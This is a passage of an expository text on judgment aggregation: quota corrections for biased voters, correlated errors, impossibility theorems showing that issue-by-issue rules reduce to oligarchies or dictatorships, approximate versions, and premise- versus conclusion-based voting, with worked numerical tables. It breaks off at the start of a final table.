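For a yes/no question, let *s* be the probability that a voter says yes when yes is correct, and *t* the probability that a voter says no when no is correct. In a large group, the share of yes votes will be close to *s* if the answer is yes and close to 1 − *t* if it is no. Any quota between these two values distinguishes the two cases, and such a quota exists whenever *s* + *t* is greater than 1. For example, if *s* is 0.4 and *t* is 0.9, most voters in a large group will almost always say no, whichever answer is correct. But about 40% will say yes when yes is correct, compared with 10% when it is not, so the group will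 almost always be right if it accepts yes with more than 25% of the vote.

The voters in the example are usually wrong when the correct answer is yes, but their votes are still informative because they say yes more often when the answer is yes than when it is no. This is why Kilinc's method can work without competent individuals, and why it sometimes gives a minority opinion more weight than the majority's.

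The same correction works for linked questions. Suppose that 30% of the electorate always votes no and the others have competence 0.8. The expected yes vote is 56% for a true premise and 14% for a false one. For the conclusion, it is 45% if the conclusion is true and at most 11% if it is false. Under majority voting, the electorate would contradict itself whenever both premises were true, accepting both but rejecting the conclusion. With a quota of 30% for a yes on each question, it would almost certainly be correct on all three, and therefore consistent, whichever premises were true.

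A lower quota can even help when nobody is biased about the premises. Voters with competence 0.6 on each premise are, in effect, biased against the conclusion, because they accept it with probability 0.36 when it is true and 0.24 or less when it is false. If the group keeps simple majorities for the premises but requires only 30% for the conclusion, the contradictions that List found in large groups disappear. A suitable quota exists whenever the competences *p* and *q* are both above one half, because *pq* is then greater than both *p*(1 − *q*) and *q*(1 − *p*), the probabilities of wrongly accepting the conclusion when one premise is false. But the group has to be large. With 101 voters, the share who accept a true conclusion typically varies by five points, almost as much as the six-point gap between 36% and the quota. With 1,001 voters, it varies by only about 1.5 points.

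This is compatible with the earlier result that quotas guarantee complete and consistent answers to the contract questions only if a yes requires a unanimous vote, because that guarantee covers every possible combination of ballots. Here consistency is very likely but not guaranteed, and only if the voters err in the way the group expects.

If the group misjudges the bias, its quota can lead it to accept false premises. Suppose it adopts the 30% quota to offset voters who always say no, but there are none, and 15% of the electorate always says yes. If the other voters have competence 0.8, a false premise will get 32% of the vote on average and will usually pass. A fixed quota also cannot correct a bias that changes direction from one case to the next, which may happen when the bias comes from the evidence rather than the voters.

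### Errors that more voters do not average out

Voters can make the same mistakes without influencing one another's votes. Even with a secret ballot, which keeps jurors from copying one another, a lying witness can mislead all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) uses the term *common causes* for factors that affect two or more votes. These include shared evidence, a shared language or methodology, and circumstances unrelated to the question, such as noise or heat in the courtroom.

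Common causes usually make the votes positively correlated. For example, if one juror is wrong, the evidence they all saw may have been misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

Each voter's error therefore has a personal part and a shared part. As the group grows, the personal parts cancel out but the shared part remains, because the same cause affects new voters too. If a witness lies to a jury, the thousandth juror to hear the testimony is no more able to detect the lie than the first. Franz Dietrich and Christian List showed in 2004 that if all voters rely on a few fallible sources, even a huge electorate can't be more reliable than those sources. Pivato (2016), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, discusses this result and gives the example of a committee of engineers who have all read the same technical reports.

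When members share their sources in discussion, each can base a judgment on more evidence, but their evidence also becomes more alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everyone ends up with all the sources in ideal deliberation. The group then benefits from sources that only some members knew about, but has fewer independent checks on a source that is wrong.

One way to deal with common causes is to include them in the description of the case. Given what the witnesses said and how hot the courtroom was, it is again plausible that the jurors err independently. But it is no longer plausible that they are competent in every case, because the evidence sometimes misleads most of them. The encyclopedia calls this a "fundamental tension" between independence and competence. A voter with a competence of 0.6 over a whole career may be right far more often in some kinds of cases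 and usually wrong in others.

### Average competence can hide opposite results

This variation strongly affects how often a group contradicts itself on linked questions. Suppose both premises are true and voters have the same competence on each. A large group will reject both premises if competence is below 0.5, contradict itself if competence is between 0.5 and 0.71, and be right about everything if it is higher. The group therefore contradicts itself as often as competence falls in the middle range.

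Three electorates with the same average competence can therefore behave very differently:

| Competence on each premise | Cases decided correctly | Contradictions | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 in every case | none | all | none |
| 0.8 in a quarter of cases, 0.6 in half, 0.4 in a quarter | a quarter | half | a quarter |
| 0.8 in half of cases, 0.4 in half | half | none | half |

The electorate in the first row gets both premises right every time, yet its decisions are always inconsistent. In the last row the decisions are never inconsistent, but all three are wrong in half of the cases. So we can't predict how often decisions will be inconsistent from voters' average accuracy alone. We also need to know whether their mistakes are concentrated in the same cases.

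When evidence is misleading, greater competence can make contradictions more common. Suppose both premises are true, but a forged document and an unreliable witness reduce voters' competence to 0.4 on each. In a large electorate, about 40% of voters accept each premise and 16% accept the conclusion, so the decision is (0,0,0). An expert then exposes part of the forgery, another witness comes forward, and competence rises to 0.6 on each premise. Both premises now pass, while the conclusion still fails. The better evidence leaves one wrong answer instead of three, but the decision is now inconsistent.

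The probability of a contradiction rises from less than 0.001 to 0.957 with 101 voters, and from 0.055 to 0.124 in a court of three. A general improvement in evidence can move some cases up into the middle range and others out at the top. Whether contradictions become more or less frequent depends on how many cases move each way.

### Following a leader

The effect of competence can be even less regular when voters copy one another. In a classic model by Boland, Proschan and Tong, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability. The model covers a single question, but we can extend it to the contract case. Suppose both premises are true and everyone, including the leader, has the same competence on each premise. Each voter copies the leader's whole ballot with probability 0.25 and otherwise judges independently.

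If the leader is right about both premises, a large electorate gets everything right at each level of competence in the table. What differs is how it responds to a leader who is wrong about at least one of them:

| Competence | Decision when the leader is wrong | Probability of a contradiction | The same with independent voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | the leader's own ballot | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | (1,1,0) | 0.51 | 1 |
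| 0.8 | (1,1,0) | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.85 | (1,1,1) | 0 | 0 |

At a competence of 0.6, the leader's followers decide every issue. A premise that the leader rejects has an expected vote share of at most 0.75 × 0.6, or 45%. The electorate always adopts the leader's ballot, which is consistent but entirely correct only 36% of the time.

At a competence of 0.7, independent voters can overrule the leader on a premise, because 0.75 × 0.7 is 52.5% of the vote. They cannot carry the conclusion, which gets only 0.75 × 0.7², or about 37%. The electorate therefore contradicts itself whenever the leader has made a mistake, which happens with probability 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. Raising everyone's competence, including the leader's, from 0.6 to 0.7 thus increases the probability of a contradiction from 0 to 0.51. The probability falls to 0.36 at a competence of 0.8 and to 0 above about 0.82.

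The last two columns also show that dependence between voters can increase or decrease consistency. Compared with independent voting, the leader makes contradictions less likely at a competence of 0.6 and more likely at 0.8.

### Voters who only tend to be competent

Dietrich and List allow for misleading cases in the second of their 2026 theorems about the median rule, which is majority voting when the issues are yes/no. The situation in this theorem includes common causes as well as the correct answers. Within each situation, voters are independent and equally competent, but their competence may vary between situations. They *tend to be competent* on an issue if, for every ε above 0, a competence of ½ + ε is at least as likely as a competence of ½ − ε. A competence of 0.3 is therefore possible, but it can be no more likely than 0.7. For issues with more than two answers, the condition applies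 separately to the probabilities of not overestimating and not underestimating the true value.

If voters tend to be competent on an issue, larger groups are at least as accurate on it as smaller ones. For yes/no questions, we can see why by pairing a situation in which competence is 0.7 with one in which it is 0.3. As the group grows, the majority becomes more reliable in the first situation and less reliable in the second by the same amount. Because voters tend to be competent, the first situation is at least as likely as the second, so the majority's overall accuracy cannot fall.

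But as the group grows, its accuracy no longer tends to 1 unless voters are competent in every situation. For a single yes/no question, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the limit as the probability that the facts are helpful, meaning that they point voters towards the right answer, plus half the probability that they are neutral.

Dietrich and List do not extend their earlier guarantee of consistency in large groups to voters who only tend to be competent. They acknowledge that the median rule does not generally avoid inconsistency under realistic assumptions, but they don't say how often inconsistency would occur. The theorem concerns accuracy on one issue at a time, so it doesn't establish whether the majority's judgments, including its errors, are consistent across issues.

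An example shows that they need not. Suppose both premises are true and voters have competence 0.8 on each premise in four fifths of cases and 0.6 in the rest. They are always competent on the premises. They accept the conclusion with probability 0.64 in the easier cases and 0.36 in the harder ones. These probabilities are equally far from one half, and the higher one is four times as likely, so voters also tend to be competent on the conclusion. The theorem therefore applies to all three issues, with these results:

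| Number of voters | Accuracy on the conclusion | Probability of a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Very large | 0.80 | 0.20 |

As the group grows, it becomes more accurate on every issue, but its probability of contradicting itself rises from 0 to one fifth. In very large groups, the contradictions all come from the harder cases, where the evidence is strong enough for a majority to accept each premise but too weak for a majority to accept both.

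Accuracy on the separate issues limits how often a group can contradict itself. Every contradiction contains at least one wrong answer, so the probability of a contradiction can't exceed the sum of the error probabilities on the three issues. In the example, a very large group is wrong about the conclusion in a fifth of cases and never wrong about the premises, so the limit is 0.20, and the group contradicts itself that often. If competence in the harder cases were 0.4 instead, the group would be wrong on all three issues in a fifth of cases. The limit would rise to 0.60, but the group would never contradict itself.

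### How much correlation is too much

Large groups can still find the truth when voters share some errors. Pivato proves that a suitable voting rule almost certainly gives the correct answer in a very large group if the average correlation between voters becomes small as the group grows and some mild further conditions hold.

For majority voting, the reason is that the variance of the share of correct votes equals the average covariance over all pairs of voters, including each voter paired with themselves. Suppose every two voters have a correlation of 0.1 and everyone has competence 0.6. The share of correct votes then has a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of at least 15 percentage points, however large the group is. If each voter's opinion is correlated only with those of a few acquaintances, the average covariance tends to 0 as the group grows, and the share approaches 60%. Pivato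 shows that the condition can hold in social networks that are not too densely connected, and after discussions in which nobody has too much influence.

The same reasoning applies to the vote shares on P, Q and R. If the average correlation tends to 0 on each, all three shares converge to their expected values, and the thresholds for independent voters still apply. With weak correlation, large groups therefore keep the benefits of large numbers but can still decide linked questions inconsistently.

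Small committees may have much stronger correlations. *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2026) studies juries in which every pair of members has the same correlation. In this model, positive correlation always makes a majority of competent jurors less reliable, and adding jurors to a correlated jury can make it less accurate. For three jurors with competence 0.6, the formula gives a majority accuracy of 0.648 if the votes are independent. If the correlation is 0.5, the accuracy is only 0.576, so the jury would do better to let one member decide.

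Their main model also lets jurors learn over time. Individual jurors become more competent, but they also form a consensus that makes their votes more correlated and limits how much they improve. With their baseline settings, juries of three or five eventually do worse than a single person who learns alone, while juries of seven or more can do better.

For a court with linked questions, correlation may nevertheless improve consistency. Suppose three judges have competence 0.6 on each of two true premises. In half of all cases they judge independently, and in the other half they all adopt one judge's ballot. The majority's accuracy on each premise is then 0.624, slightly below the 0.648 it would be if the judges always voted independently. But the probability of a contradiction falls by half, from 0.124 to 0.062, because identical, consistent ballots cannot produce one.

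Who consults whom also affects how correlated votes become. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, model a campaign on a single yes/no question. A few leaders never change their votes. The other voters start without reliable information and repeatedly consult an acquaintance or a leader, each time adopting either that person's current view or the opposite one.

If voters who listen to leaders and to one another end up more likely to be right than wrong, a majority of them is more likely to be right than a randomly chosen voter. But the majority can be less accurate than it would have been if voters had listened only to the leaders. In simulations, networks dominated by a few well-connected people produced more strongly correlated votes and less accurate majorities than networks in which people mostly influenced their neighbours.

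These studies of correlated majorities deal with one question at a time. Kopecky and Betz examine whether majority decisions on several sentences are consistent in *Inconsistent Belief Aggregation in Diverse and Polarised Groups*. In their simulations, groups with very diverse opinions ran a significant risk of inconsistency, while polarisation did not have this effect. In the extreme case of polarisation, a group consists of two camps, and all members of a camp cast the same consistent ballot. The majority then adopts the larger camp's ballot as a whole. A contradiction cannot arise in such a group because it requires at least three different ballots.

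## Why no other issue-by-issue rule solves the problem

Adjusting the quotas can make contradictions rare if voters err in a predictable way. But to guarantee consistency and answer every question, a court has to require unanimity for each yes. The court could also try other issue-by-issue rules, such as giving some judges more votes than others, or letting one panel decide on the contract and another on the breach. Neither change helps much as long as the decision on each issue depends only on the votes on that issue.

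### The first impossibility theorem

In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet the following conditions if a group of two or more people votes on at least P, Q and "P and Q":

- **Universal domain:** The rule gives a decision for every possible combination of consistent ballots.
- **Anonymity:** The decision depends on how many people cast each ballot, but not on who they are.
- **Systematicity:** The decision on each proposition depends only on the votes on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. If the same people accept two propositions, the group accepts both or neither.
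- **Rational decisions:** The decision answers every question and satisfies the constraint.

The proof in Endriss uses an odd number of voters, *n*. Let (*n* − 1)/2 voters cast (1,1,1), one cast (1,0,0), one cast (0,1,0), and the remaining (*n* − 3)/2 cast (0,0,0). With three voters, this is the contract case. The answers "P", "Q" and "not R" each have (*n* + 1)/2 supporters. Anonymity and systematicity together require the group to treat equally popular answers alike, so it must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction, and so is accepting none, because the group must then accept "not P", "not Q" and "R".

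If an even number of voters split evenly on P, the group would have to accept both P and "not P", or neither.

List and Pettit point out that the theorem still holds if voters may cast inconsistent ballots, because the rule then has to work for even more combinations of ballots.

Systematicity is the most questionable condition, and List and Pettit call it "demanding". It combines *independence* and *neutrality*. Independence means that the group decides each issue from the votes on that issue alone. Neutrality means that the group treats all propositions alike, including a proposition and its negation. A court that requires more votes to find a breach than to find no breach violates neutrality, although it may have good reasons to do so.

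Giving up anonymity but keeping neutrality helps very little. *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation* (Nehring and Puppe, 2010) considers independent rules that satisfy *unanimity* (the group adopts any answer that everyone gives) and *monotonicity* (extra support for an answer never causes the group to reject it). If such a rule is also neutral and always gives consistent, complete decisions, it must be a dictatorship unless every minimal inconsistent set has only two members, in which case majority voting is already consistent. Any improvement on majority voting must therefore come from treating some issues or answers differently from others.

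### For a conjunction, only oligarchies remain

Suppose we drop neutrality and anonymity, and require only independence, unanimity, and consistent, complete decisions. We can then work out every remaining rule for the contract problem.

A set of voters is *winning* on an issue if the group accepts the issue when exactly those voters say yes. At first, each issue may have its own winning sets.

1. Suppose everyone accepts Q, and a set of voters S accepts P. The group accepts Q by unanimity, so it must accept R exactly when it accepts P. The voters who accept R are also exactly those in S. S therefore wins on R if and only if it wins on P. The same argument with P and Q exchanged shows that all three issues have the same winning sets.
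2. Suppose S and T are both winning sets, S accepts P, and T accepts Q. The group accepts both premises, so it must accept R. But only the voters who belong to both S and T accept R, so the overlap of two winning sets is also a winning set.
3. Suppose S is a winning set and T contains S. Let T accept P and S accept Q. The voters who accept R are those in S, so the group accepts R and must therefore accept P. This means that T is a winning set too.
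4. Let O be the overlap of all the winning sets. By step 2, O is itself a winning set. It cannot be empty, because the group rejects anything that everyone rejects. Every winning set contains O, and by step 3 every set that contains O is winning.

The group therefore accepts an issue exactly when every member of O accepts it. Such a rule is an *oligarchy*, and a dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member. Every oligarchy is consistent on this problem, because its members all accept R exactly when they all accept P and all accept Q. *Aggregation of binary evaluations* (Dokow and Holzman, 2010) states the same result.

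The proof does not assume monotonicity, which follows from step 3. It also rules out separate panels for the two premises. Suppose judge 1 alone decides on the contract and judge 2 alone decides on the breach. If they vote (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), the court accepts both premises, so it must find the defendant liable although neither judge voted for liability. If they both vote (0,0,0), their votes on liability are the same as before, but the court must find the defendant not liable. No rule based only on the votes on liability can give both verdicts.

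If the rule treats all voters alike, O must contain everyone. In the contract case, the court then decides (0,0,0). It finds no valid contract and no breach, although two of the three judges found a contract and two found a breach. This decision is consistent, but no judge voted for it.

Dropping unanimity allows a few more rules. For example, the court could always reject P and R and decide Q by majority. This rule is consistent and treats all judges alike, but no plaintiff could ever win. If we also require that each issue can go either way, the oligarchies are again the only rules left. *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (2025) extends the general theory to rules that need not respect unanimity.

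### One faulty voter can block everything

When O contains everyone, acceptance requires unanimity, so a single faulty voter can block every acceptance by casting (0,0,0), even if a hundred others vote to accept. Screening does not help, because this ballot is consistent. Under majority voting, one faulty voter can change the result on an issue only if the others are tied.

Honest mistakes have the same effect. Suppose both premises are true and voters judge each with competence 0.9, independently of one another. The unanimity rule gives three correct answers only if nobody makes a mistake:

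| Number of voters | All three answers correct under majority voting | All three answers correct under the unanimity rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.905 | 0.531 |
| 11 | 0.991 | 0.098 |
| 101 | more than 0.999 | less than one in a billion |

The unanimity rule protects against false acceptances, because a false premise passes only if every voter is wrong about it. It might therefore suit a small group for which a false acceptance would be disastrous, but a large group using it would hardly ever accept anything.

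A smaller oligarchy is harder to block. If one of 101 voters is faulty and the group picks three oligarchs at random, the faulty voter is among them only about 3% of the time. But the other 98 votes are ignored. With both premises true and no faulty voters, the probability of three correct answers is 0.53, the same as for a group of three under the unanimity rule. With a dictator, the probability is higher, at 0.81.

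If the group does not screen its ballots, even the unanimity rule can produce an inconsistent decision. Suppose everyone casts (1,1,1) except one faulty voter, who casts (1,1,0). The premises pass unanimously but the conclusion fails.

If voters may cast any ballot, no issue-by-issue rule that lets every issue go either way is consistent. Some pattern of votes on P makes P pass, some pattern of votes on Q makes Q pass, and some pattern of votes on R makes R fail. Because ballots are unrestricted, all three patterns can occur in the same vote.

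### When only a dictator remains

With other constraints, even oligarchies may fail. Nehring and Puppe explain when this happens by tracing how accepting one answer can require accepting another. An answer *x* *conditionally entails* an answer *y* if some minimal inconsistent set contains both *x* and the opposite of *y*. Anyone who accepts everything in the set except the opposite of *y* must accept *y*. For example, if {P, Q, not R} is a minimal inconsistent set, then P entails R for anyone who accepts Q, and P entails "not Q" for anyone who rejects R.

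A constraint is *totally blocked* if a chain of such steps leads from every answer to every other, including its opposite. Nehring and Puppe prove that a constraint is totally blocked exactly when dictatorships are the only rules that satisfy independence, unanimity and monotonicity and produce consistent, complete decisions.

Voters who can carry one proposition can also carry any proposition it conditionally entails, so the power to decide passes along at each step. Suppose *x* conditionally entails *y*, so that *x* and not-*y* belong to a minimal inconsistent set. Let a set of voters S accept both *x* and *y*, let everyone else reject both, and let all voters accept the other members of the inconsistent set. Each ballot leaves out one member of that set, so each can be consistent. If S can carry *x*, the group accepts *x* and the other members, so it must also accept *y*. Only S supports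 *y*, so S can carry *y*.

In a totally blocked problem, a set of voters that can secure one answer can therefore secure every answer. When the voters divide into two camps over an issue, one camp must win, and that camp could also win on any other issue. Endriss shows that the overlap of two winning sets is also a winning set, much as in the contract problem, so there is a smallest winning set, O.

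O can have only one member. Suppose it had more, and let *i* be one of them. Either *i* alone is a winning set, or everyone except *i* is. In the second case, the overlap of that set with O, which is O without *i*, is also winning. Both cases give a winning set smaller than O, which is impossible. O's only member is therefore a dictator.

No step in the contract problem leads from a no to a yes, so the problem is not totally blocked, and an oligarchy can make a no easier to reach than a yes. Dokow and Holzman observe that non-dictatorial rules exist for every problem with two unrestricted premises and one conclusion that depends on them. They suggest that this may be why List and Pettit needed a condition as strong as systematicity.

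This escape disappears if the court must also decide whether at least one of the plaintiff's two allegations is true. For the "and" conclusion, the court must accept P exactly when every member of some fixed group accepts it. For the "or" conclusion, the same proof with yes and no exchanged shows that the court must accept P exactly when at least one member of some fixed group accepts it. Both requirements can hold only if both groups consist of the same single judge, so only dictatorships are possible, as Dokow and Holzman show.

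Rankings are totally blocked too, because the two possible cycles give steps in both directions. This gives a version of the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. If voters rank three or more alternatives without ties and the group decides each pair from the votes on that pair, only dictatorships satisfy both unanimity and consistency. Nehring and Puppe find the same for a committee election with at least three candidates, if voters must elect at least one but cannot elect them all.

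Dokow and Holzman drop monotonicity and prove that dictatorships are the only remaining rules if and only if the constraint is totally blocked and does more than fix whether certain groups of issues have an odd or even number of yeses. Suppose R means "P and Q have the same answer". The permitted ballots are then (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), which all have an odd number of yeses. This constraint is totally blocked, but a group with an odd number of voters can use a *parity rule*, which accepts an issue if an odd number of voters say yes.

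The parity rule is consistent and treats all voters alike, but it is useless in practice. With three voters, a proposal fails if two vote yes, and passes if one of those two switches to no. A single faulty voter who knows the other ballots can also choose any consistent decision, because each consistent ballot leads to a different decision. Dokow and Holzman reasonably call this escape "narrow and unattractive".

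The table shows which rules are available if we require only independence, unanimity and consistent, complete decisions:

| Constraint | Totally blocked? | Available rules |
|---|---|---|
| P implies Q | no | majority voting with an odd number of voters, and others |
| R exactly when P and Q | no | oligarchies only |
| R exactly when P and Q, and S exactly when P or Q | yes | dictatorships only |
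| Ranking of three or more alternatives | yes | dictatorships only |
| R exactly when P and Q have the same answer | yes | parity rules only, among all voters or a fixed odd number of them |

Kirousis and colleagues show that a constraint is totally blocked exactly when two voters have no consistent issue-by-issue rule except letting one of them dictate everything. If the rule must follow the voters whenever they agree, they can decide an issue in only four ways: follow the first voter, follow the second, say yes if both do, or say yes if either does. We can therefore check a constraint by trying every combination of these across the issues. The contract rule is not totally blocked, because requiring both voters to say yes on each of the three issues always gives a consistent result.

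A rule without a dictator can still be unfair, because one person might decide most of the issues. Nehring and Puppe also ask when a monotone rule can treat all voters alike, whatever their number. They find that this is possible only if some consistent ballot contains at most one answer from each minimal inconsistent set. The group can then use that ballot as its default and change an answer only if every voter disagrees with it.

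For the contract rule, the only such ballot is (0,0,0), which gives the unanimity rule again. In another example, an employer must hire at least as many women as men, and the default is to hire all the women and none of the men.

### Estimates and other many-valued issues

Dietrich and List extend the problem to issues with more than two possible answers. They give these figures for the example of experts who estimate output per worker, the number of workers and the product of the two, total output (GDP):

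| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers (millions) | GDP (billions of euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 | 3,016 |

Each expert's figures are consistent, but the medians of the first two columns imply a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, and the averages imply 3,090 billion.

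The first theorem in their 2026 paper shows that this is not a peculiarity of medians and averages. It applies whenever the answers to three or more issues can contradict one another although any smaller selection of them is compatible. No rule can then satisfy six conditions. Four of them are universal domain, anonymity, independence and consistent decisions. The other two are:

- **Pairwise neutrality:** If the group divides between two complete sets of answers and one camp gets its way, that camp would also get its way if the two camps exchanged answers.
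- **Reinforcement monotonicity:** The group's decision does not change if one more person adopts it.

For yes/no issues, the unanimity rule violates only pairwise neutrality. If one judge casts (0,0,0) and two cast (1,1,1), the single judge prevails, but would lose if the two sides exchanged ballots. The corresponding rule for estimates adopts the lowest figure on each issue, but it does not even give consistent results. In the table, the lowest estimates of output per worker and number of workers imply a GDP of 2,175 billion euros, while the lowest estimate of GDP is 2,756 billion.

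The theorem covers many kinds of issues, but it is less precise than the results for yes/no questions. It shows that the six conditions are incompatible, but doesn't identify the rules that remain if we drop one.

### Does it help to tolerate a few contradictions?

The theorems so far require consistency for every combination of ballots. A group might accept a rule that fails only once in a million votes if that let it avoid an oligarchy.

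Nehama (2018), in *Approximate Judgement Aggregation*, studies this possibility for the conjunction problem. He considers rules that are consistent for all but a small share δ of the possible combinations of ballots. The rules may also depart from independence, as long as they give the same decision as some independent rule for all but a share δ of the combinations. The theorem applies if

δ < *C*ε⁴/*n*²,

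where *n* is the number of voters, *C* is a constant and ε can be any positive number. Every such rule then accepts one of the premises in less than a share ε of all combinations, or agrees with some oligarchy in more than a share 1 − ε of them.

The bound weakens quickly as the group grows. With ten times as many voters, the theorem covers only rules that produce contradictions a hundredth as often. It therefore leaves open whether a large electorate could use a rule that is very rarely inconsistent but does not resemble an oligarchy.

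Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues (2019) settle this in *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* for groups that decide all three issues by the same rule. If the rule produces contradictions rarely enough, it must be close to an oligarchy or a constant answer. For any chosen degree of closeness, there is a contradiction rate low enough to guarantee it, and this rate does not depend on the number of voters. The theorem does not specify the rate.

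Both studies assume an impartial culture, with independent voters and equally likely ballots. Under this assumption, an oligarchy of *m* members accepts a premise with probability 1/2ᵐ. A rule that accepts each premise at least a tenth of the time and almost never produces a contradiction must therefore be nearly the same as an oligarchy of one, two or three people, and voters outside that group could hardly ever affect the result.

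Changing the quotas, for example, does not give a better compromise. In a large group with an impartial culture, majority voting produces a contradiction 25% of the time. If the group keeps simple majorities for the premises, the best quota for the conclusion is slightly more than a quarter of the votes, which reduces the rate only to about 18%. Higher quotas for the premises prevent contradictions, but mostly because the group then rarely accepts a premise. With 101 voters and a quota of 60%, a premise passes only about 2% of the time.

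Filmus (2026), in *Classification aggregation*, proves a similar theorem for groups that sort objects into categories and must not leave any category empty. For example, suppose three managers assign four doctors to wards A, B and C:

| | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Doctor 3 | Doctor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager 1 | A | A | B | C |
| Manager 2 | A | B | A | C |
| Manager 3 | B | A | A | C |
| Majority | A | A | A | C |

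Each manager staffs every ward, but the majority leaves ward B without a doctor.

Earlier theorems showed that if a group decides on each object separately and must never leave a category empty, only dictatorships respect unanimity. Filmus proves that even if the group accepts a small risk of an empty category, its decisions must almost always follow one person's choices, possibly with the categories relabelled. This holds if the risk is low enough and no object nearly always ends up in the same category, except when there are two objects and two categories. Again, how low the risk must be does not depend on the number of voters.

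Here voters still choose independently and from the same distribution, but it can be any distribution that gives every permitted classification a positive probability and treats the categories alike. Filmus also reports a theorem that he and Alekseev proved in 2026 for every constraint on yes/no issues. They showed that a rule that is almost always consistent must be close to one that is always consistent, under any distribution that gives every permitted ballot a positive probability.

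These theorems apply less to real electorates than they may seem to. Nehama calls the impartial culture "certainly unrealistic". In a large group, this assumption makes nearly every vote on a premise very close, so the results based on it mainly concern close votes. Real voters also share evidence, follow leaders and belong to camps, and none of the theorems allows for such dependence.

Even the theorem for other distributions assumes that the distribution stays the same from one case to the next. If opinion clearly favours one side on every issue, a quota rule in a large group nearly always gives the same decision, so the rule is almost constant in the theorem's sense. But that decision may be correct, and the rule may give a different one when the facts change.

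For example, a large group with competence 0.6 that uses simple majorities for the premises and a 30% quota for the conclusion will nearly always decide (1,1,1) if both premises are true and (1,0,0) if only the first is. The group's decision is almost constant within each kind of case but differs between them. The approximate theorems therefore don't rule out using quotas to correct predictable errors. They do show that if an issue-by-issue rule for the contract questions almost never produces a contradiction when votes are close and independent, it must either give nearly all the power to a few people or nearly always give the same answer on at least one premise.

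### Is independence a reasonable demand?

The main reply to all these theorems is that linked issues should not be decided in isolation. Dietrich and List ask why the collective estimate of GDP should depend only on individuals' estimates of GDP, when estimates of the workforce and its productivity "seem relevant too".

Two sets of ballots in the contract case show what independence excludes:

| | First court | Second court |
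|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | (1,1,1) | (1,1,1) |
| Judge 2 | (1,0,0) | (0,0,0) |
| Judge 3 | (0,1,0) | (0,0,0) |

In both courts, only judge 1 votes for liability. Independence requires the court to decide liability from those votes alone, so an issue-by-issue rule must give the same verdict in both. But a majority accepts each premise in the first court and rejects each premise in the second. If the verdict should follow from what most judges think about the premises, the first defendant is liable and the second is not.

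Independence has practical advantages. Nehring and Puppe note that it lets a group vote on one question at a time and keeps the order of the votes from affecting the results. It also prevents someone from changing the answer to one question by adding others to the agenda. Dietrich and List value it mainly because every rule immune to strategic voting must satisfy it.

These are good reasons to keep independence when doing so requires little sacrifice, as it does for constraints on which majority voting is safe. For the contract rule, however, keeping it means accepting an oligarchy or a veto for every voter. The practical benefits also don't show that the judges' views on the premises are irrelevant to the verdict. A court that insists its answers must fit together already treats the questions as connected, so it can hardly object in principle to considering them together.

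Some of the remedies List and Pettit discuss already do this. For example, a group might let a chairperson decide only when the majority's answers contradict one another, so whether the chairperson decides depends on the votes on all the issues.

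## Voting only on the premises or only on the conclusion

The simplest way to let the votes on one question affect the answer to another is to vote on fewer questions. Under *premise-based voting* (premise voting), the judges vote only on P and Q, and the court works out R from the results. This gives up independence, because the verdict depends on the votes on other questions. Under *conclusion-based voting* (conclusion voting), the judges vote only on R. This gives up completeness, because the court takes no view on P or Q.

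In the contract case, the defendant is liable under premise voting, because both premises pass, but wins under conclusion voting. The two procedures disagree exactly when issue-by-issue majority voting would be inconsistent. Both premises pass whenever R does, so a plaintiff who wins under conclusion voting also wins under premise voting, and whenever the procedures disagree, the plaintiff wins only under premise voting.

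If "or" links the premises, conclusion voting accepts more often instead. Miyashita (2017), in *Binary Collective Choice with Multiple Premises*, proves that these are the only patterns in which one procedure always accepts at least as often as the other. The theorem covers voting rules under which extra support never turns acceptance into rejection and no single voter has a veto. If the conclusion is "at least two of these three premises hold", each procedure sometimes accepts what the other rejects.

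### Which procedure is more often right

Suppose again that three judges err independently and have competence 0.6 on each premise. These are the probabilities of a correct verdict under each procedure:

| | Premise voting | Conclusion voting |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| One premise true | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Both premises false | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The gap in each row is the probability of a collective inconsistency. Premise voting decides every inconsistent case for the plaintiff, which is right in the first row and wrong in the other two.

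Overall accuracy therefore depends on how often plaintiffs deserve to win. If each premise is true in half of all cases, independently of the other, conclusion voting is slightly more accurate with three judges (0.73 versus 0.71), and premise voting is slightly more accurate with eleven (0.784 versus 0.776).

We can also use the votes to estimate which verdict is more likely to be correct. If each premise was 50% likely to be true before the vote, a two-to-one majority for it raises that to 60%. Both premises together are then only 36% likely, so in the contract case the defendant is probably not liable. Premise voting still finds the defendant liable because it treats two weakly supported findings as settled. If the judges' competence were above 0.71, or if each premise had won by three votes instead of one, the defendant would probably be liable.

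A correct verdict may also rest on mistaken reasons. List uses a distinction by Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz between reaching the right conclusion "regardless of reasons" and reaching it "for the right reasons". Premise voting reaches it for the right reasons when a majority is right about each premise, even if the two majorities are made up of different judges. Conclusion voting does so only when the same majority of judges is right about both premises.

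By this stricter standard, premise voting is never worse than conclusion voting, because if a majority of judges are each right about both premises, then a majority is right about each premise. With the same three judges, premise voting succeeds with probability 0.42 and conclusion voting with probability 0.30, whichever premises are true. When both premises are false, conclusion voting gives the correct verdict 93% of the time, but a majority rejects R for the right reasons only 30% of the time.

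As the group grows, these probabilities approach 0 or 1. List gives the limits for voters whose competence on each premise is above one half:

| | Premise voting, by either standard | Conclusion voting, regardless of reasons | Conclusion voting, for the right reasons |
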